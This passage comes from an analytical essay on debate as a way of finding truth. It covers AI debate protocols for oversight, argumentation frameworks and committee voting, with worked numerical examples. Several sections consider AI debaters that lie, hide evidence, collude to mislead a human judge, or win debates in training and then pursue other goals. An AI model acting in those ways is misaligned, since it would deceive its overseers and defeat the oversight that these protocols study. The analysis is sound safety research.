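She has to find an error in Bob's probabilities to profit, so a flaw that neither of them can locate no longer helps her.

The rewards work the same way at each level. When Alice splits the subclaim she has picked, Bob estimates the new parts, and she gains or loses according to the gap between his old estimate and what the new ones imply. At the bottom, the judge checks one small claim, which settles the last estimate. The stakes rise at every level, so if Bob gives false estimates early and corrects them later, he loses more from the correction than he gained.

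An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Without stability, Bob could move slightly on many subclaims and greatly change the conclusion while losing little himself. Stability is not needed to stop a dishonest Alice. The protocol tends to reject a correct but unstable argument, which loses a true answer but does not endorse a false one.

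With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the guarantee gives an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/4⁴, or 1/256, on suitable questions, whatever Bob does. If she answers a fifth of the questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her expected reward to little more than four-fifths of that. Honesty still gives her a higher expected reward, but the difference is less than a thousandth of the stake in the final round, so detecting it in training would take many debates.

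The result also has limits that matter for self-interested players:

- The guarantee is about a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. The proof constructs Bob's reply by a procedure that uses the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say plainly that nobody can run it. It shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him in some other way.
- The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2³*q*, where the whole of 3*q* is the exponent and *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. For ten subclaims this is about a billion. That is awkward, because the most natural stable arguments rest on many independent pieces of evidence.
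- The guarantee is an average over questions. To keep Alice's errors below 5% when ρ = 4 and there are three levels, the theorem lets its conditions fail on only about four questions in 100,000.

An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake. They also designed the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Jonah Brown-Cohen.

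### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues keep the stability condition but drop the probability estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, using weights that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can check it directly.

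The measure they use is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set *B* of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers on all of them would reverse her conclusion. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ_{*i* ∈ *B*} *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

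Bob picks each subclaim with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form a sensitive block, so their weights *t*ᵢ add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a subclaim she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are wrong.

Suppose the claim is that most of nine drug trials were favourable. The first three rows below show how the sensitivity depends on how many trials Alice says were favourable. The last row shows an argument in which all nine steps must hold.

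| Conclusion holds if | Subclaims Alice calls true | Errors that would overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| most are true | 8 of 9 | 4 | 2 |
| most are true | 6 of 9 | 2 | 3 |
| most are true | 5 of 9 | 1 | 5 |
| all are true | 9 of 9 | 1 | 9 |

In a two-level version of the example, each trial took place at five hospitals and counts as favourable if patients improved at a majority of them. The judge can check one hospital's records. The highest permitted sensitivity is 3, and Alice says six trials were favourable when only four were.

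1. Bob picks one of her six trials at random. At least two of the six were not favourable, so he picks one of these with probability at least 1/3.
2. Alice has to defend that trial. She says that patients improved at three of its five hospitals, which also has a sensitivity of 3. In fact they improved at two at most.
3. Bob picks one of the three hospitals at random. At least one of her three statements is false, so he finds a false one with probability at least 1/3.
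4. The judge checks that hospital's records, and Alice loses if her statement about it was false.

A single run catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. With *d* levels, the probability is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses a run, so the rules can make Alice lose the whole debate if she loses one run. At a 1/9 chance per run, the chance of catching the lie within 26 runs is above 95%.

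With only 45 hospitals, the judge might as well check them all, but the method saves work on larger arguments. If there are 99 trials with 99 hospitals each, and Alice claims two-thirds at both levels, the sensitivity is just under 4. The judge then needs 47 checks for the same confidence, out of 9,801 hospitals.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can learn about it only by asking. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the judge's final questions are all different, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ*ᵈ* judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε, even with an honest Bob helping. In the larger example, 95% reliability requires at least 14 judgements. With fewer, someone could reverse the conclusion by altering a set of hospital records that the checker would probably miss.

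### How far honesty is dominant

Because these guarantees hold for each question and against every opponent, Li and colleagues call honest and correct play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is right for Alice whenever she has a suitable argument, since honesty then wins every time. It is not quite right for Bob. In a single run, if he happened to know which trial was false, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random. Random choice is safe against every Alice, but it is nearly as good as anything else he could do only after many runs. Bob's strategy also isn't honest in the ordinary sense, because he asserts nothing about the subclaims and needs no beliefs about them.

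The qualification for Alice is more serious. Suppose that five of the nine trials were favourable. Her conclusion is true, but if she says "five", her argument has a sensitivity of 5 and she loses at once. If she says "six", she passes the test and loses a run only if Bob finds the trial she wrongly counted as favourable and then a false statement about it. If that trial failed at just three of its hospitals, she can keep her chance of losing each run down to 1/18, which gives her a 23% chance of surviving 26 runs. On questions with no suitable argument, a player who wants to win will exaggerate. The theorem excludes such questions, but a developer may not know in advance which they are.

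They could be common. A mathematical proof in which all 1,000 steps must hold has a sensitivity of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems sensible, but many practical arguments, such as a safety plan in which every safeguard is necessary, are more like the proof than the drug trials.

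The judge's reliability also matters more as the tree gets deeper. If a single loss decides the debate and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, an honest Alice loses 38% of debates that have 47 runs. The rules could allow her a few losses, since a liar would lose more often. But with ρ = 4 and five levels, a single run may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a liar, and the judge's ordinary errors could easily hide a difference that small. Whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions was an open problem in the paper on doubly-efficient debate, and the later protocols still treat the judge's answers as correct.

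### Does this literature study the right game?

Sornwanee argues that this work does not analyse the game that AI agents would actually play in a debate. In Sornwanee's account, Irving and colleagues mention that debate is zero-sum but do not formalise or analyse the game, and Kovařík and Carey let the designer choose the agents' payoffs. Prover-estimator debate requires someone to observe the truth that the debate is meant to find, and doubly-efficient debate creates a fictitious game only for analysis and training.

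Part of this is mistaken. In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a zero-sum game for each question. The players can choose any program as a strategy, and their payoffs are the probabilities that the judge accepts or rejects the claim. The side with the right answer has a strategy that wins at least three times in five against every opponent. No player can get less in a Nash equilibrium than it could guarantee itself, so the right side wins at least that often in every Nash equilibrium, including the subgame perfect equilibria that Sornwanee uses. The payoffs in prover-estimator debate depend on what the debaters say, on random draws and on the judge's check of one small claim, so they don't require observing the hidden answer either. Only the proof uses the hidden answer, to construct Bob's reply.

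The objection that the game is fictitious is stronger. Sornwanee takes the agents' wishes as given, including a possible wish that the human be wrong. The debate protocols assign payoffs during training, on the assumption that the models will pursue them. A model could learn to win debates in training and pursue a different goal afterwards, when there may be no human judge. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, the user of a trained system trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. If both would rather mislead the user, the theorems give no reason to expect Bob to object.

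The best reply is that honesty in these protocols can survive a good deal of ill will. Suppose Sornwanee's agents play the drug-trial debate, on a question with a suitable argument. Each gets 1 for winning, plus ε if the human ends up with the true answer, and ε is negative. Let *p* be the probability that the debate exposes a lie by Alice if Bob plays properly. She gets 1 + ε from telling the truth and expects 1 − *p* + *p*ε from lying, so she prefers the truth if

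ε > −*p*/(1 − *p*).

In a single run, where *p* may be as low as 1/9, she tells the truth as long as ε is above −1/8. After 26 runs the limit is about −20. Bob gets 1 + ε if he exposes a lie and nothing if he doesn't, so he will try to expose it as long as ε is above −1. So with enough runs, both play honestly unless they care more about misleading the human than about winning. In Sornwanee's own game with two agents, the limit is −1/2, because the second agent can join a lie and share the reward. Players in a zero-sum debate can't share the reward this way, although agents who met repeatedly might still find ways to trade favours.

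This reply works only because the judge can check a hospital's records. Sornwanee's human judge cannot check anything and finds a piece of evidence for a false answer almost as convincing as one for the true answer. Much of the disagreement about which game the agents play therefore comes from different assumptions about what the judge can do.

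## Do the arguments that win point to the truth?

In the drug-trial debate, a lie usually leads to a false statement about some hospital's records, which the judge can check. Chung and Duggan's players face no such check. They work through a fixed list of arguments, and the result depends on which position each argument ranks first. Chung and Duggan note that epistemic democrats, a group of political theorists, value public deliberation because they think it can track the correct answer. Chung and Duggan don't claim this for their own theory. The calculations below on counting, weighing and splitting arguments add a true position to their model to find how often the debate ends on it. These calculations are not in their paper.

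### Counting arguments

Suppose a pupil painted a picture, and two curators have to agree whether its label should name the pupil or the master. Clara wants it to name the pupil, and David wants the master. Both accept that the canvas favours the pupil and that the brushwork and the signature favour the master. With only two positions, an argument can't be used again once a curator has used it to back the position it favours. Either curator may use any argument, even to back a position they oppose or one that already stands.

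The label currently names the pupil, and Clara speaks first.

| Clara's first move | David's reply | Arguments left | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| backs the master with the brushwork | backs the pupil with the canvas | signature | master |
| backs the pupil with the canvas | backs the master with the brushwork | signature | master |
| changes nothing | backs the pupil with the canvas | brushwork, signature | master |

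Opening with the signature instead of the brushwork makes no difference. In two of the rows, David argues for the pupil to use up Clara's only argument. Every remaining argument then favours the master, and Clara cannot stop David from using one.

The same reasoning works for any odd number of arguments. Each player uses up the other's arguments, and the side that started with more still has one at the end. So when there are two positions, the compromise position of Theorem 5 is the one that most arguments support.

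Now suppose that each of *n* arguments independently favours the true position with probability *q*. The debate ends on the truth with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *qᵏ*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* arguments out of *n*. For three arguments and *q* = 0.7, this is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

| Number of arguments | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.4 |
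|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.267 |

This is the formula of Condorcet's jury theorem, with arguments in place of jurors. More arguments help if a typical argument is more likely than not to favour the truth, and otherwise they do harm. Heckett and Conitzer make a similar assumption when they expect the correct side to have more and better arguments. This is plausible for many questions, but it can fail where appearances mislead. For example, if a workshop trained its pupils to paint like the master, most arguments about who painted a picture may favour the wrong person, and a more thorough debate would then be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

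The arguments also have to be independent. If all nine rest on a single old inventory, they are right or wrong together, and the probability stays at 0.7. With an even number of arguments, the result also depends on who speaks first. If there are two arguments and *q* is 0.7, they disagree 42% of the time, and the first speaker wins when they do. The debate therefore ends on the truth with probability 0.91 if the truth's advocate speaks first and 0.49 if the opponent does.

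### Weak arguments, strong arguments and split ones

Suppose the canvas came from a mill that opened after the master's death. The master could not have painted the picture, but David still gets his label, because two arguments favour the master, only one favours the pupil, and the model does not account for how strong each argument is.

The loss can be large. Suppose every dispute includes one conclusive argument for the truth and two weak ones, each of which independently favours the truth 60% of the time. The debate reaches the wrong conclusion whenever both weak arguments favour the wrong side, which happens in 0.4² = 16% of disputes, while someone who relied only on the conclusive argument would always be right.

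Splitting an argument, as the wife could do with performance, can also turn a true outcome into a false one. Suppose the canvas and the pigments favour the pupil and only the brushwork favours the master, so the label names the pupil. David then splits the brushwork argument into three, one each for the faces, the hands and the sky. The count is now three to two for the master, although nobody has learned anything new. A player can do this as easily for a false position as for a true one.

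### The pull towards the middle

With more than two positions, the debate favours whichever position lies in the middle of the players' preferences. Suppose the picture might be by the master, a pupil or a rival painter. David prefers them in that order, and Clara in the reverse order. The compromise position is then the pupil, unless more than half of the arguments put the master first or more than half put the rival first.

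Suppose there are nine arguments, each of which puts the true painter first with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4. The evidence is then equally good whoever painted the picture. If the pupil painted it, the debate reaches the truth about 90% of the time. If the master or the rival did, the debate reaches the truth only when at least five of the nine arguments point to that painter, which happens just 50% of the time.

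The middle position can win most often even when it has the least support. If each argument puts the pupil first with probability 0.2 and the master and the rival with probability 0.4 each, the debate still ends on the pupil 47% of the time and on each of the others 27% of the time. Which answer has this advantage depends on what Clara and David would like to print on a label, which isn't evidence of who painted the picture.

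### Arguments that attack other arguments

Counting arguments goes wrong because it ignores how they affect one another. Dung (1995) built a theory around this relation in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, and a lot of later work in computer science uses it. The theory treats arguments as points in a graph, with an arrow from one to another if the first attacks the second. It doesn't specify what the arguments are about.

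Several rules can decide which arguments in such a graph are acceptable. The most cautious of the standard ones works as follows:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. Any argument that the procedure neither accepts nor rejects stays undecided.

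The number of arguments on each side does not matter under this rule. If the argument about the mill attacks every argument for the master, and no argument attacks it, David can split the brushwork argument into ten without changing the verdict. But somebody has to decide which attacks succeed, and a mistake in that decision can make the verdict false.

A debate can replace the procedure. In *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)*, Caminada describes a game in which a proponent defends a claim against an opponent. The opponent objects with an argument that attacks the proponent's latest unsettled claim, and the proponent must answer with an argument that attacks the objection. The opponent must withdraw any objection that fails, and must concede a claim once all the objections to it have failed. If either player raises an argument that has already come up, the proponent loses,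 because the proponent has the burden of proof.

Suppose David is the proponent, Clara is the opponent and there are four arguments:

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The master painted the picture, because the bill of sale names him. | none |
| B | The bill proves nothing, because a dealer reported that the workshop's clerk put the master's name on pupils' work. | A, C |
| C | The clerk was honest, so the dealer's report is wrong. | B |
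| D | The dealer later admitted inventing the report. | B |

Nothing attacks D, so the procedure accepts it and rejects B. It then accepts A and C, whose only attacker was B.

In the game, David claims A and Clara objects with B. If David answers with C, Clara can object with B again, since B attacks C as well. The repetition ends the game, and David loses. If he answers with D, Clara has no objection. She must concede D, withdraw B and concede A, so David wins.

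Caminada proves that the proponent can always win if the claim is in the grounded extension and can never win otherwise. A single win therefore shows that the claim is acceptable, but a loss may only show that the proponent chose badly, as David did with C. To win when the claim is acceptable, the proponent only needs to answer each objection with whichever of its attackers the procedure accepts earliest. The game then takes two moves for each argument raised, so David's win takes six.

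Whether a claim is acceptable depends on which arguments are available. Suppose someone forged the dealer's admission and Clara can prove it. Her proof is a fifth argument, which attacks D and is not attacked by any other argument. The procedure now rejects D, leaves B and C undecided because they attack each other, and no longer accepts A. If Clara's proof has burned, she can't make this argument, and David wins even though a pupil painted the picture.

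### Arguments that it pays to hide

Caminada's players can use any argument in the graph. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) distinguishes such games, which serve to define acceptability, from strategic argumentation, in which players have private arguments and choose which to reveal. Revealing all of them can be a mistake. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) gives an example of a player who cannot prove her thesis if she does. As its title indicates, choosing what to reveal can also be computationally hard.

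Rahwan and Larson show how hiding an argument can pay. Their example is abstract, but it fits the following story about a drug trial:

| Argument | Who holds it | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | company | The backup files are corrupt. | 2 |
| 2 | hospital | Backup files preserve the trial's records. | 3 |
| 3 | regulator | The trial's records are lost, so its results do not count. | 4, 5 |
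| 4 | company | The trial shows that the drug works. | none |
| 5 | company | The trial shows that the drug is safe. | none |

If everyone reveals everything, the grounded extension contains arguments 1 and 3, and the company's claims about the drug fail. If the company keeps quiet about the corrupt files, the extension contains 2, 4 and 5. Rahwan and Larson assume that each player wants as many of its own arguments as possible to be accepted, so the company prefers the second result, where two of its arguments are accepted instead of one. A company that cared only about establishing that the drug works would hide argument 1 too.

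They assume that someone verifies whatever the players put forward, so players cannot invent arguments but can still withhold real ones. They consider such withholding almost impossible to detect.

Rahwan and Larson also prove that full disclosure is a dominant strategy if no player's arguments attack one another, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. The company fails this test because a chain of three attacks leads from argument 1 to argument 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the company could also prove that the records were never lost, this sixth argument would defeat argument 3. All four of the company's arguments would then succeed, and it would have no reason to hide any of them.

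Rahwan and Larson say that the listener reaches the correct outcome when everyone discloses. "Correct" here means the outcome that all the players' arguments taken together support, which may still be false if the players have all missed something. The theorem is also least likely to apply when a player has learned that its favourite position is false, which is when disclosure matters most. That player holds at least one argument against its position, and so has something to hide.

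An opponent may raise that argument, as the rival dealer did with the inspection report. If the regulator also knew about the corrupt files, it would mention them, and the company would gain nothing by staying silent.

### Debaters who disagree about what defeats what

Rahwan and Larson assume that everyone agrees on which arguments attack which. Bonzon and Maudet (2011), in *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion*, drop this assumption and allow more than two debaters. The debaters all know the same arguments and care about whether a single claim is accepted. They are split into two sides by whether they accept the claim on their own view of the attacks, but members of a side do not coordinate.

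The sides take turns. On each turn, one member either asserts an attack or denies one already asserted, and the move must immediately change the claim's status. An attack counts only while more members have asserted it than have denied it. The debate ends when the side whose turn it is can't make such a move.

Suppose a committee of three is debating claim *c*. Member 1 believes that *a* attacks both *b* and *c*. Member 2 believes that *a* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *c*. Member 3 believes only that *b* attacks *c*. Members 1 and 3 therefore reject *c*, and member 2 accepts it.

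| Turn | Member | Move | Status of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | asserts that *a* attacks *c* | rejected |
| 2 | 2 | denies it | accepted |
| 3 | 3 | asserts that *b* attacks *c* | rejected |
| 4 | 2 | asserts that *a* attacks *b* | accepted |
| 5 | 3 | denies it | rejected |

Member 2 has no further move, so the committee rejects *c*. Bonzon and Maudet compare this result with the committee's merged view, which keeps each attack that a majority believes in. Two members believe that *a* attacks *b*, and at least two believe that *b* attacks *c*, but only one believes that *a* attacks *c*. In the merged view, *a* therefore defeats *b*, the only argument against *c*, and *c* stands. No order of moves can lead the debate to accept *c*. Member 1 could break the tie over whether *a* attacks *b*, but that would help *c*, so member 1 stays silent.

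The larger side doesn't always win either. In another example, two members oppose the claim, but each believes in a different attack on it. The single defender denies both attacks, and since each has only one supporter, neither survives. In a third example, with five members, either side can win, depending on which moves the members make. Bonzon and Maudet prove that if neither side has enough members both to establish and to remove the same attack, some sequence of moves leads to the merged result, but the debate may not follow that sequence.

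They use the merged view as their standard because it is not obvious what the correct outcome for a group would be. If the members are fairly good judges of arguments, the merged view may also be a guide to the truth. If each of three members independently judges an attack correctly with probability 0.7, the majority is right about it with probability 0.784, by the same formula as before. When a member stays silent for strategic reasons, the group loses this advantage. In the committee's debate, two of the three members believed that *a* attacks *b*, but the outcome did not reflect their view.

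### Facts revealed to a judge

Unlike these models, a simple model that Kovařík and Carey call feature debate connects an argument to the facts that would make its conclusion true. It describes the world *w* by an infinite list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, …, each a number between 0 and 1. The debate is about the value of some function *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the master painted a given picture.

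The two debaters know every feature. They choose answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ at the same time and then take turns to reveal one feature each, until both have had *N* turns. A coin toss decides who begins. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is, updates on the revealed features and ends with an estimate *f̂*. The first debater's payoff is

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and the second debater's payoff is the negative of this, so each wants to be closer to the judge's estimate than the other.

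Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters cannot misreport a feature, because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. But debaters can choose which features to reveal, and the judge updates as though nobody had chosen them. The human in Sornwanee's paper makes the same mistake.

### When the best answer is the true one

Once the debaters have given different answers, one wants a high estimate and the other a low one. Let *f̂*↑↓ be the final estimate if the first to speak pushes it up and the second pushes it down, and let *f̂*↓↑ be the estimate if their roles are reversed. Having the last word never hurts, so *f̂*↑↓ is never greater than *f̂*↓↑. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between these two values. The largest possible error in a given world is therefore

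max(|*f̂*↑↓ − *f*(*w*)|, |*f̂*↓↑ − *f*(*w*)|).

If the question depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them without help. Both values then equal *f*(*w*), and only the true answer is optimal. This is not guaranteed for questions that depend on *N* + 1 features. For some of them, the error in the worst world is 1, the largest possible, and for others the average error is 1/2.

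Suppose a shipment is safe only if it has passed four independent tests, and the judge gives it a 10% chance of having passed each one. It has in fact passed all four. If each debater has three turns, the one arguing that the shipment is safe can reveal three passes, and the other can use theirs on irrelevant facts. The judge ends at 10% because the fourth result hasn't been revealed. Both debaters foresee this and answer "10%", although they know that the shipment is safe. With a fourth turn each, both would give the true answer. Later AI debate protocols, such as the one by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also have trouble with claims that require many steps to hold at once.

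In other cases the last speaker decides the result. Suppose a lamp starts off, and flipping any of its twenty switches turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. The judge thinks each switch has a one in a thousand chance of having been flipped, but someone has flipped all twenty, so the lamp is off. Each time a debater reveals a flipped switch, the judge assumes it is the last one and changes sides with about 98% confidence. In a debate with three turns each, the last speaker can reveal either another flipped switch or an irrelevant fact, whichever leaves the judge on the speaker's side. Almost any answer is then optimal, including answers close to "certainly on".

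A debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe facts that seem to refute the true answer until someone reveals a second, equally unlikely fact that cancels the first. For example, if a shipment has no permit but is exempt from needing one, pointing out the missing permit forces the other side to use a turn explaining the exemption. If explaining away one fact takes several turns, a dishonest debater can use up the honest one's time with little effort.

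### A strong case that takes too long to make

Kovařík and Carey also study questions on which each fact is independent evidence. They express the strength of a fact as a logarithm:

log(P(fact | answer is yes) / P(fact | answer is no)).

The judge adds these numbers to the initial log-odds. Each debater therefore reveals the strongest facts for their own side first, and the order of speaking does not matter. In the only equilibrium, both debaters answer with the probability the judge would end up at.

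In the earlier example, a pupil painted the picture. Suppose the judge initially gives this a 50% chance. Ten small technical details are each twice as likely in a pupil's work as in the master's, and two documents are each four times as likely to exist if the master painted the picture. Together, the evidence favours the pupil by 2¹⁰ to 4², or 64 to 1, so the judge should put the probability that a pupil painted it at 98.5%.

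| Turns for each debater | Odds on the pupil | Answer both debaters give | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 78.5 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 48.5 |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 18.5 |
| 10 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 0 |

Two experts debate whether a master or his pupil painted a picture. Both know that the evidence overwhelmingly favours the pupil, but in a short debate both answer that the master probably painted it. This is because the wrong answer has two strong pieces of evidence, while the right answer has many modest ones that take longer to present.

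Feature debate does avoid the curators' mistakes because it weighs evidence by its strength. A player who cited the fact about the mill would win at once, and splitting the brushwork into three weaker pieces would only take up more turns.

A more careful judge could also do better. In the debate with four turns each, anyone arguing for the master would run out of relevant evidence after two turns and start citing irrelevant facts. A judge who noticed this could infer that the rest of the evidence favoured the pupil. With only two turns each, the judge would not get this clue.

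Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting failures by reversing the order of speaking. If this changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The test would detect the failure in the lamp example but miss those in the shipment and picture examples, where the order makes no difference and the error can be large. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a debate tracks the truth.

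Short debates are safer when most features matter little. Suppose that each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and that debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time. If *L* is the most that the answer can vary, Kovařík and Carey's proof shows that after *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns each the error is at most

*L*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

For *L* = 1, this is about 0.11 after 15 turns and 0.006 after 55.

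### Claims that commit a debater

The shipment case goes wrong because debaters can only reveal single facts. Kovařík and Carey think AI debate may depend on letting debaters make broader claims that an opponent can refute. They imagine a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, with a judge who can inspect just one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The claims become more specific until the debaters disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge can check.

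A claim of this kind would settle the shipment case in one exchange. One debater would say the shipment passed all four tests, and the other would have to name a test it failed. The judge would check that test and find that the shipment had passed it. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener avoided every mistake in this way, and AI debate protocols such as the one by Li and colleagues rely on the same idea.

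This depends on the judge's check. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a zero-sum debate with no limits on how persuasively the debaters can present evidence for either answer. The judge then can't guarantee a lower error rate than they would have had without listening. In the worst equilibrium, which economists call a babbling equilibrium, the debaters' messages give the judge no new information about the right answer. The debaters are as opposed as in feature debate, but the truth no longer limits what either of them can show.

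## Is agreement a sign of truth?

In a short feature debate, both debaters may give the same wrong answer although they know better. An observer who saw only the matching answers could easily take them as confirmation. How much agreement on a position *x* should count for follows from Bayes' rule:

odds on *x* afterwards = odds on *x* before × P(all back *x* | *x* is true) / P(all back *x* | *x* is false)

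Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, they all say "yes" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 when the answer is yes and 0.2³ = 0.008 when it is no, so their agreement on "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 64. If the second and third only repeat the first, their agreement multiplies those odds by 4, the same as one person's answer.

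Strategic players can make agreement even weaker evidence of truth. Chung and Duggan's couple settle on the same car in every debate, so we learn nothing from the mere fact that they agree. Three of Sornwanee's ill-disposed agents always agree on the false answer, so the ratio is zero.

### A committee that has to be unanimous

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002), in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, find that people share less information and make more mistakes when a vote must be unanimous than under majority rule. Requiring unanimity seems sensible when mistakes are costly, because members then have to convince every doubter, but this finding counts against it.

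Their model fits a hospital committee of three doctors who must choose between the current drug and a new one. Each doctor privately leans towards one of the drugs, perhaps because it is easier to administer, and the others don't know which. With probability *q*, a doctor has also seen a piece of evidence, which points to the better drug with probability *p*. A doctor's payoff is λ if the committee picks the drug they lean towards, plus 1 − λ if it picks the one better for patients. The doctors all speak at once, can say anything they like, and then vote.

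If λ is below (2*p* − 1)/2*p* (0.375 for *p* = 0.8), one more piece of evidence on one side than the other is enough to convince every doctor, whatever their leaning. If the evidence cancels out or nobody has any, each doctor votes for the drug they lean towards.

Suppose Nora leans towards the new drug and has seen no evidence. If the others believe what they hear, she could claim to have seen evidence for the new drug. Her claim can change the result in three situations:

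| The other two doctors | Majority rule | Unanimity needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| have no net evidence, and both lean to the old drug | committee switches, Nora gains | committee switches, Nora gains |
| have no net evidence, and lean different ways | no effect, as the committee switches anyway | committee switches, Nora gains |
| have one piece of evidence for the old drug, and both lean to the new one | committee switches, Nora loses | no effect, as Nora votes against switching |

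In the last situation, Nora learns from the discussion that the old drug is probably better and now wants to keep it. Under majority rule, the other two outvote her because her false claim has cancelled the real evidence. This risk can keep her honest. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, full disclosure by everyone is an equilibrium when λ is at most about 0.2. This limit falls towards zero if almost all doctors have evidence or almost none do.

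If the switch needs all three votes, Nora can exaggerate and still block the switch if the discussion reveals evidence against it. The lie never hurts her and sometimes helps, so she tells it however small λ is, and her colleagues can no longer take such claims at face value. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that in pure strategies, where nobody randomises, no equilibrium under unanimity always produces the decision fully informed members would make. Some equilibria under majority rule with discussion do.

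Discussion under unanimity can even do harm. In some equilibria, the committee picks a drug that all its members would reject if they knew all the evidence, in cases where a vote without discussion would have gone the right way. Under majority rule, discussion adds no mistakes of this kind. Without discussion, a majority makes such a mistake when one doctor has evidence and the other two have none and lean the other way. This happens at most one time in nine. (Austen-Smith and Feddersen give one in eighteen, which counts mistakes in only one direction.)

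Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that full sharing depends on the doctors not knowing one another's leanings. Suppose everyone knows that Nora leans towards the new drug and the other two towards the old one. If she falsely claims to have evidence for the new drug and the others have no evidence, she wins. If one of them has evidence for the old drug, her claim cancels it, but the other two still vote for the old drug, so she has risked nothing by lying. They also show that a unanimity rule supports full sharing only if everyone knows that all the members always want the same thing, and such a committee has the least need for a veto.

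Mathis (2011) extends the model to verifiable evidence. Nora could still keep quiet about evidence against the new drug, and her veto would make this safe too. Her colleagues could best defend themselves by treating silence with suspicion, as the used-car buyers did.

### Unanimous votes that mean little

A majority vote can be unanimous just because everyone expects it to be. If two of the three doctors vote for the old drug, the third doctor's vote changes nothing. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for all three to vote for the old drug, whatever the evidence, and the same is true of the new one. The economists Gerardi and Yariv used this fact to prove that, once people can talk before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same equilibrium outcomes. Austen-Smith and Feddersen exclude such equilibria by assuming that people vote as if their own vote could decide the outcome.

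People can also agree on a verdict and disagree about the facts. In an earlier draft, Austen-Smith and Feddersen describe a "justificatory" consensus, in which members accept a decision because none can offer a legitimate argument for another one. For example, jurors who may use only admissible evidence can all vote to acquit even though some privately think the defendant did it. Their unanimity is good evidence that the prosecution's admissible case was weak, but much weaker evidence that the defendant is innocent.

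### Speakers who guard their reputations

Advisers with no stake in a decision may still want to look well informed. In the same draft, Austen-Smith and Feddersen mention work by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) on how such advisers can herd when they know different things and speak in turn.

A simple case shows why the order matters. Two engineers have to say whether a bridge is safe, and it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each has a private clue. The senior engineer's clue is right 70% of the time, and the junior's 60%. Both want their answers to prove correct.

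Suppose the senior speaks first and says "safe", but the junior's clue points the other way. The junior combines the two clues and gets odds of 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6, or a 61% probability that the bridge is safe. So the junior also says "safe", as they would have with a favourable clue. Anyone who hears the two engineers agree should therefore put the probability at 70%, the same as after hearing the senior alone.

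If the junior speaks first and says "safe", a senior whose clue points to "unsafe" puts the probability of "safe" at 39% and says "unsafe", so the senior's answer now always reveals their clue. If both say "safe", both clues point that way, and the probability of "safe" is 78%.

Letting the less expert speak first is not enough in a larger group. Suppose two juniors, whose clues are each right 65% of the time, both honestly say "safe". Their clues together favour "safe" by about 3.4 to 1, while a contrary clue held by the senior favours the opposite answer by only 2.3 to 1, so the senior will agree with them either way. The engineers could avoid this by writing down their answers before anyone speaks, so that none of them can follow another.

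### Jurors who speak up only when they are losing

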